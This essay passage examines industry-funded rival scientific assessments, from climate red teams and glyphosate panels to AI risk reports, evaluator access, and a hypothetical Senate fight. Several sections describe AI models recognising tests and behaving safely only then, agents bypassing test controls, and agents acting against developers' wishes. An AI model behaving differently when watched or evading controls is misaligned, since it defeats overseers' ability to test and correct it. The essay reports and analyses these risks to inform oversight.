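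The IPCC made several changes, including the protocol for correcting errors that it adopted in May 2011 (IPCC 2011). It did not fully separate reviewing from writing, because the same bureau still selected the authors and the review editors of the 2013 report.

### Red teams

Some critics want assessments to face organised opposition. In *A ‘Red Team’ Exercise Would Strengthen Climate Science*, Koonin (2017) proposed a method borrowed from national security. A red team of scientists would criticise an official report, a blue team would answer, and the two would keep exchanging documents in public. A commission would moderate and then hold hearings on the remaining disputes. Koonin argued that the result was not "preordained" and that the consensus might emerge stronger.

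In *Can a Red Team Exercise Exorcise the Climate Debate?*, Majkut (2017) urged climate scientists to see a red team exercise as an opportunity, provided it was done properly. A public exchange could force sceptics to commit to specific claims, and would leave a record of which claims their opponents had answered.

WRI's *Pruitt’s “Red Team-Blue Team” Exercise a Bad Fit for EPA Climate Science* argues that the method suits defence and intelligence planning, where it can encourage new ideas, but cannot determine what is true about the climate. Scientific American's *“Alternative Facts” about Climate Change*, an opinion article, calls the Trump administration's version an attempt to create confusion. The Conversation's *Red team-blue team* also describes it as part of a political campaign against the EPA's climate work.

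Giving two teams equal standing creates a false balance, and this problem with the method would outlast the motives of particular officials. The method's success also depends heavily on who appoints the teams and the commission. In 2025 Koonin joined the Climate Working Group, which lacked most of the safeguards he had proposed, including an official blue team and a public exchange of documents. The group's failure is therefore not a fair test of his original plan, but the omissions show which parts of such a plan a government is likely to drop.

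### Testing for honest dissent

Disclosure has to cover who chose the authors and who saw or edited the drafts, as well as who provided the money. The Energy Department named the Climate Working Group's five authors, but the government disclosed which federal employees had reviewed their report only after a judge ordered it to in January 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

The authors must also be free to publish findings the sponsor dislikes, which depends on both who chooses them and who edits their work. Gilmore and her colleagues propose a tax on industry to pay for research. An independent body would manage the money, and rules would stop companies from influencing the work or taking credit for it.

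An honest review discusses the strongest evidence against its conclusion and explains why that evidence should count for less. It also corrects its mistakes promptly, without being forced to by a court or a journal.

The InterAcademy Council's review does well on most of these tests. The council disclosed its $950,000 contract with the UN Environment Programme and the governments that contributed. The contract created a conflict of interest, because the programme is one of the IPCC's parent bodies and might have preferred a lenient verdict. But the council published serious criticisms, and it listened to both the IPCC's scientists and their opponents. Twelve outside experts reviewed its draft. The council kept the draft and their review confidential, so it was less open than the IPCC, whose published comments had allowed the council to reconstruct the glacier mistake.

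Monsanto's glyphosate panels fail on disclosure and correction because their declaration of interests was false and they corrected it only after the journal investigated. The company's editing also casts doubt on their independence. They do better on contrary evidence because they discussed the studies behind IARC's decision and explained why they read them differently.

A reader in 2016 could not have known that the declaration was false. Without relying on the sponsor's word, they could check only how contrary evidence was treated.

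## Could an industry-backed rival assessment of AI risk emerge?

Two official bodies now assess the risks of artificial intelligence, and either could give a government grounds to restrict a valuable product. As of December 2026, industry does not seem to have funded a review to rebut their findings, although a small one could have escaped notice. Companies lobby over AI laws, and independent researchers have criticised the official work, but neither is a counter-assessment. Whether anyone sponsors one will depend partly on how much companies can achieve inside the official process.

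### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 asked for a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI. The second edition of that review, the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. The British government commissioned it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the project. Its staff work at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, the Montreal institute he founded.

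The 2026 edition covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task, and focuses on risks from the most capable ones. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and his colleagues found growing evidence for several risks, including cyberattacks, and warned that safety tests had become less reliable because models more often detect when someone is testing them.

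More than 30 people wrote the text, and none lists a commercial AI developer as an affiliation. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the draft. So did 30 organisations listed as civil society, including NASSCOM, the trade association of the Indian software industry.

Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations also reviewed the draft, but they could give only technical advice. The writers decided the final text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. This protects the text from diplomats, but it also means that governments have not committed to the findings. The writers considered comments and used them "where appropriate", and their account of the process mentions no published comments or replies. The InterAcademy Council could look up such exchanges when it reconstructed the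 IPCC's glacier mistake, but an outsider who suspected that a company had softened a passage here could not.

China nominated an expert. The United States is not among the countries listed, and it declined to back the 2026 edition after backing the first.

American researchers still did much of the work, and they disagreed about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity, was a senior adviser. So was Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, whose colleague Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. The two argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. Some of the eminent sceptics a sponsor might look for had therefore already helped with the official report, which makes it harder to claim that its authors shut out dissent.

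### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. More than 2,600 people applied for its 40 seats. The Secretary-General proposed a list, and the Assembly appointed the members to three-year terms.

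The consensus had gone by February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. They were approved by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States against them, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Euronews (2026) reported that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, although the panel has no regulatory power. Ukraine objected to the Russian member because of his links to a state-owned bank.

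The United Nations' panel first met in March and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. It concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* web page. The panel can also respond to events between reports. In September it warned about weak safeguards after AI agents bypassed controls during a security test involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

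The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the founding resolution left the panel's rules of procedure undefined because governments could not agree on them. At the IPCC, by contrast, member governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest and the preparation of reports. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, Britain urged them to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish the procedure.

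A rival panel could also point out that the two official bodies overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the safety report. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, as was the case with the German and European verdicts on glyphosate.

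### The worry about capture

Five of the 40 panel members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce or the Russian bank Sberbank, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. They serve in a personal capacity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed that the panel's experts have no direct ties to industry or government. That rule would have removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it would also have excluded people who know how companies build and test AI systems.

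In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) object that the report includes no declarations of individual members' interests and does not explain how the panel manages them. The United Nations does require members to disclose any interest that could create a conflict. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which grew out of a technology fortune) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. It was supposed to document disagreements, but it published a "broad consensus" and stated only that no member was expected to endorse every point.

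Tucker and his colleagues also found that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own products but itself relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Bengio and his colleagues partly address this problem in the safety report by putting an asterisk beside references that come from AI companies or mostly from their staff. Readers can then see which evidence to treat with caution, but the asterisks don't make up for the lack of independent research.

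Tucker's group says none of this is evidence of capture. One of its five members, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so at least one of the critics wanted it to exist. A sponsor could later quote independent criticism like this for its own purposes.

Companies have other ways into the UN. In July 2026 its telecommunications agency convened an AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. Andy Jassy of Amazon is a member, according to Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site. The commission gives executives a platform with the UN's name on it, though it is not a counter-assessment. British tobacco companies had a similar advantage through the scientists they nominated to a government committee.

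### Money and unwelcome results

AI companies also pay for much of the research that an assessor would review. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares this funding with the tobacco industry's. At four leading universities, more than half of the computer scientists whose funding sources were known had received money from large technology companies. A sponsor could therefore recruit from a large pool of respected people who have already taken industry money, though the finding does not show that the money changed their results.

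Companies have more direct control over what their own employees publish. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out a few months later.

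Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two of its economic researchers. OpenAI replied that it had expanded the team's work. These two disputes became public because people left and talked. The disputes are weak evidence of how often companies hold back results, since outsiders are unlikely to hear about a paper that an employee quietly drops.

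Political spending is much larger than any plausible budget for a review. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. The InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC cost $950,000, so a review on that scale would cost less than 1 per cent of Leading the Future's initial commitments. But a sponsor could spend the money on advertising instead, and may not bother with a scientific panel if it can defeat a bill's author in an election.

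### Who can test the models

Researchers who want to study an unreleased AI model have to ask its developer, whereas epidemiologists could count lung cancer deaths without a cigarette company's permission and climate scientists have their own thermometers and satellites. Bengio and his colleagues point out that developers disclose little about a model's training data, the problems that arose during its development, or its results in internal tests. Companies also use internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell. Building a comparable model to check their claims would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

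Some developers let outside evaluators test their models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and says some of this testing is open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, so it depends on them mainly for access.

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for a trial assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The companies had a say in which private information METR could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, it leaves out nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but readers of Monsanto's papers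 had no such assurance.

METR also reviewed the section on the danger of AI automating research in an Anthropic risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic was changing its report during the review, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

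In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work more closely with company staff. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
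| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Groups publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |
| Main limitation | Other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish | The agreed scope may leave out a question |

Anthropic gives one group deeper access, while OpenAI gives four groups narrower access. Under both arrangements, the company could end an evaluator's access. A developer that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one, and will be most tempted to do so when an unfavourable review could delay an important product. METR works with both companies, and there are so few qualified evaluators that one that loses its access is hard to replace.

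The same control would help a rival panel, because a developer could show a friendly panel thousands of favourable internal tests that the official assessors had never seen. The panel could then truthfully claim to have considered more evidence, as Monsanto's panels did when they used unpublished company studies. Nobody outside the company could tell what it had left out.

### Why clean tests prove little

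Evidence on AI is easy to share selectively because many tests are small and their results vary. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of runs, and twenty teams each test it 100 times. The probability that a team sees nothing wrong is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so about seven teams will honestly report a clean result. If the model also recognises half of the tests as tests and behaves safely in them, the dangerous behaviour appears in only 0.5 per cent of test runs. The probability of a clean result then rises to 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, and about twelve teams will report one. A sponsor could fill a chapter with these reports without altering them.

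Pooling the tests would help with the first problem, as it did with the studies of second-hand smoke, but not with the second, because more runs cannot reveal behaviour that a model shows only outside tests.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The UN panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the figures in the February 2026 safety report were too low by a factor of roughly three to six by December. An assessment that took three years, as the IPCC's do, would describe systems whose successors could already handle tasks 35 to 500 times as long. A rival could therefore call any official finding obsolete and often be right, although the newer systems may well be more dangerous than the ones the assessors examined.

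Forecasting an AI catastrophe is harder than assessing the harm from smoking. By 1964 the Surgeon General's advisers could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can count past cases of an AI system escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, so experts have to argue from experiments, smaller incidents and theory. A panel that wrote "there is no evidence that this has ever happened" might be correct and still tell a legislator little about what could happen next year. Because of the same uncertainty, some experts who expect little danger will turn out to be right, and an official panel could exaggerate the risk.

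### A divided industry

Tobacco companies kept a common position for decades and admitted the danger only in private, whereas leading AI developers have discussed the dangers of their products in public. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as did Elon Musk. In November Amodei proposed a law that would include mandatory outside testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. If the same companies sponsored a panel that played down the risk, lawyers could quote these statements against them at a hearing.

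David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage. Large developers can afford evaluators and compliance staff, while a new competitor may not be able to, so a strict law could protect the companies that asked for it. On this view, the leading companies' warnings are a reason to distrust an official assessment that repeats them.

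The argument is a reasonable caution about motives, but it does not show that the warnings about AI risk are false. It also fits some proposals better than others, since a rule that applies only to the most expensive models costs a small company nothing. Still, it means that industry could bias an official assessment of AI in either direction. Assessors who rely on developers might miss a danger the companies are hiding or overstate one the companies find useful.

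The most likely private sponsors of a rival panel are investors, chipmakers, trade associations or developers that oppose the leading companies' proposals. A government could also commission one, as the US Energy Department did on climate. The US government has already rejected the UN panel. According to *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it also announced a framework for evaluating the most capable AI systems in the summer of 2026 but decided not to publish it. The framework is not a counter-assessment, and there is no sign that officials are planning one, but outsiders cannot compare its standards with the official panels' findings because it is unpublished.

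### Reviews written by AI

Until recently, a thousand-page review took a team of experts months or years. In March 2025 a small journal, *Science of Climate Change*, published *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis*, which disputed the IPCC's conclusions. The paper lists Grok 3 beta, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as its lead author. Its human co-authors, Jonathan Cohler, David Legates, Franklin Soon and Willie Soon, said that Grok wrote the whole manuscript under their guidance. Willie Soon is a long-standing critic of mainstream climate science whose earlier research had received more than $1 million from fossil fuel interests.

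Supporters promoted the paper online as the first peer-reviewed climate study led by an AI, but scientists were unimpressed. Agence France-Presse reported that the paper appeared in the journal 12 days after submission and cited disputed papers by Willie Soon and by the journal's editor. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates research misconduct, pointed out that the authors had not published their prompts. Without the prompts, nobody can tell how much of the argument came from Grok and how much from the people instructing it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work.

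The paper had little scientific influence, but it shows how a sponsor might gain from naming a machine as the author, since some readers will assume that software has no financial interest. But the person who chooses the prompt and the sources may have one, and in a review of AI risk, so may the company that made the model.

A sponsor could also ask for many drafts and publish only the one it liked. If a model produced the desired conclusion in one draft out of twenty, a sponsor that requested 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one such draft (1 − 0.95^60). This is like running many small studies and reporting only the favourable ones, except that each attempt costs a few dollars. Publishing the prompts would not reveal this selection unless the sponsor also disclosed the number of drafts.

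Official assessors can use the same AI tools. The UN panel cites evidence that AI may have cut the work of screening research papers by about 60 per cent in some settings. AI can also quickly check whether a cited study supports the sentence that cites it, which would catch many of the errors in a careless review. It is less useful for deciding how much weight each study deserves, and experts would still have to sign the reply. AI has therefore made counter-assessments much easier to produce but only somewhat easier to answer.

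### A hypothetical scenario

This scenario is invented. In May 2027 the UN panel concludes that developers cannot reliably control their most autonomous agents. A US senator cites this finding in a bill that would require outside testing before release and a 90-day wait between generations of models. Opponents could block the bill if 41 of the 100 senators refused to end debate.

The best protection at this point is an official report that is hard to attack. If the panel had published its members' interests and disagreements and the comments on its drafts, as Tucker and his colleagues recommend, a rival would have fewer legitimate complaints to make. This would take staff and time. The IPCC's full procedure would be far too slow for AI, so the panel might publish comments and replies only for its most important conclusions. Some company experts might refuse to serve if they had to disclose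 their investments.

In June a trade association whose members oppose the bill gives $2 million to a new institute through a fund that does not name its donors. The institute describes itself as independent. Because it is private, the advisory committee law used against the Energy Department does not apply. The Senate committee could still require anyone who submits a review to name the original source of the money and everyone who saw a draft. This rule would take the committee little effort, but it would discourage some honest donors who fear retaliation, and a sponsor could avoid it by making general grants long before the bill appeared.

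The institute recruits twelve respected computer scientists who have already written that fears of losing control are exaggerated. Nobody tells them what to conclude. The committee could announce that it will give more weight to reviews whose authors include people who disagree, and ask each panel how it chose its members. This policy would be easy to adopt, but a sponsor can satisfy it by adding one dissenter, and sincere sceptics should not have to recruit opponents before they can publish a review.

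Two developers then give the panel the results of 4,000 internal safety tests, nearly all of which found no problems, and do not mention 300 others. An AI system drafts most of the 700-page review in three weeks, and the experts edit it. The most useful safeguard would be to require developers to register important safety tests with a public body before running them and to deposit all the results. An official could then see that 300 were missing. Evaluators would also need a legal right of access that a company could not withdraw after an unwelcome report.

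This is also the most expensive safeguard. A public body would have to hire people who can earn far more at the companies, and store material that criminals and foreign governments would like to steal. Developers might run fewer tests if every bad result went to an official, unless the law also required a minimum number of tests. Registration also would not catch a model that behaves well only during tests.

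The institute publishes its review, with a "Summary for Policymakers", two days before the Senate hearing. News reports quote one expert from each side. The UN panel could keep a small team ready to answer within days, starting with the claims that matter most to the bill. The panel's members have other jobs, so somebody would have to pay for the staff. A reply would also draw more attention to the review, and one written in two days would contain mistakes. The Senate committee could avoid the rush by refusing to consider any review that arrived less than a month before a hearing, but that would also exclude late evidence of a real danger.

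At the hearing, several senators say the experts are divided and propose a nine-month study. If capabilities keep growing at the rate the UN panel cites, the length of tasks AI can complete will double once or twice before the study is finished, and opponents can then say the study describes old models. The committee could question both sets of authors under oath and make the developers produce the missing tests. It could also pass the testing requirement for two years and study it while it is in force, so that delay no longer automatically favours the sponsor. If the sceptics were right, the country would have had two years of unnecessary tests and slower products, and Congress might find the requirement hard to remove once evaluators and large companies depended on it.
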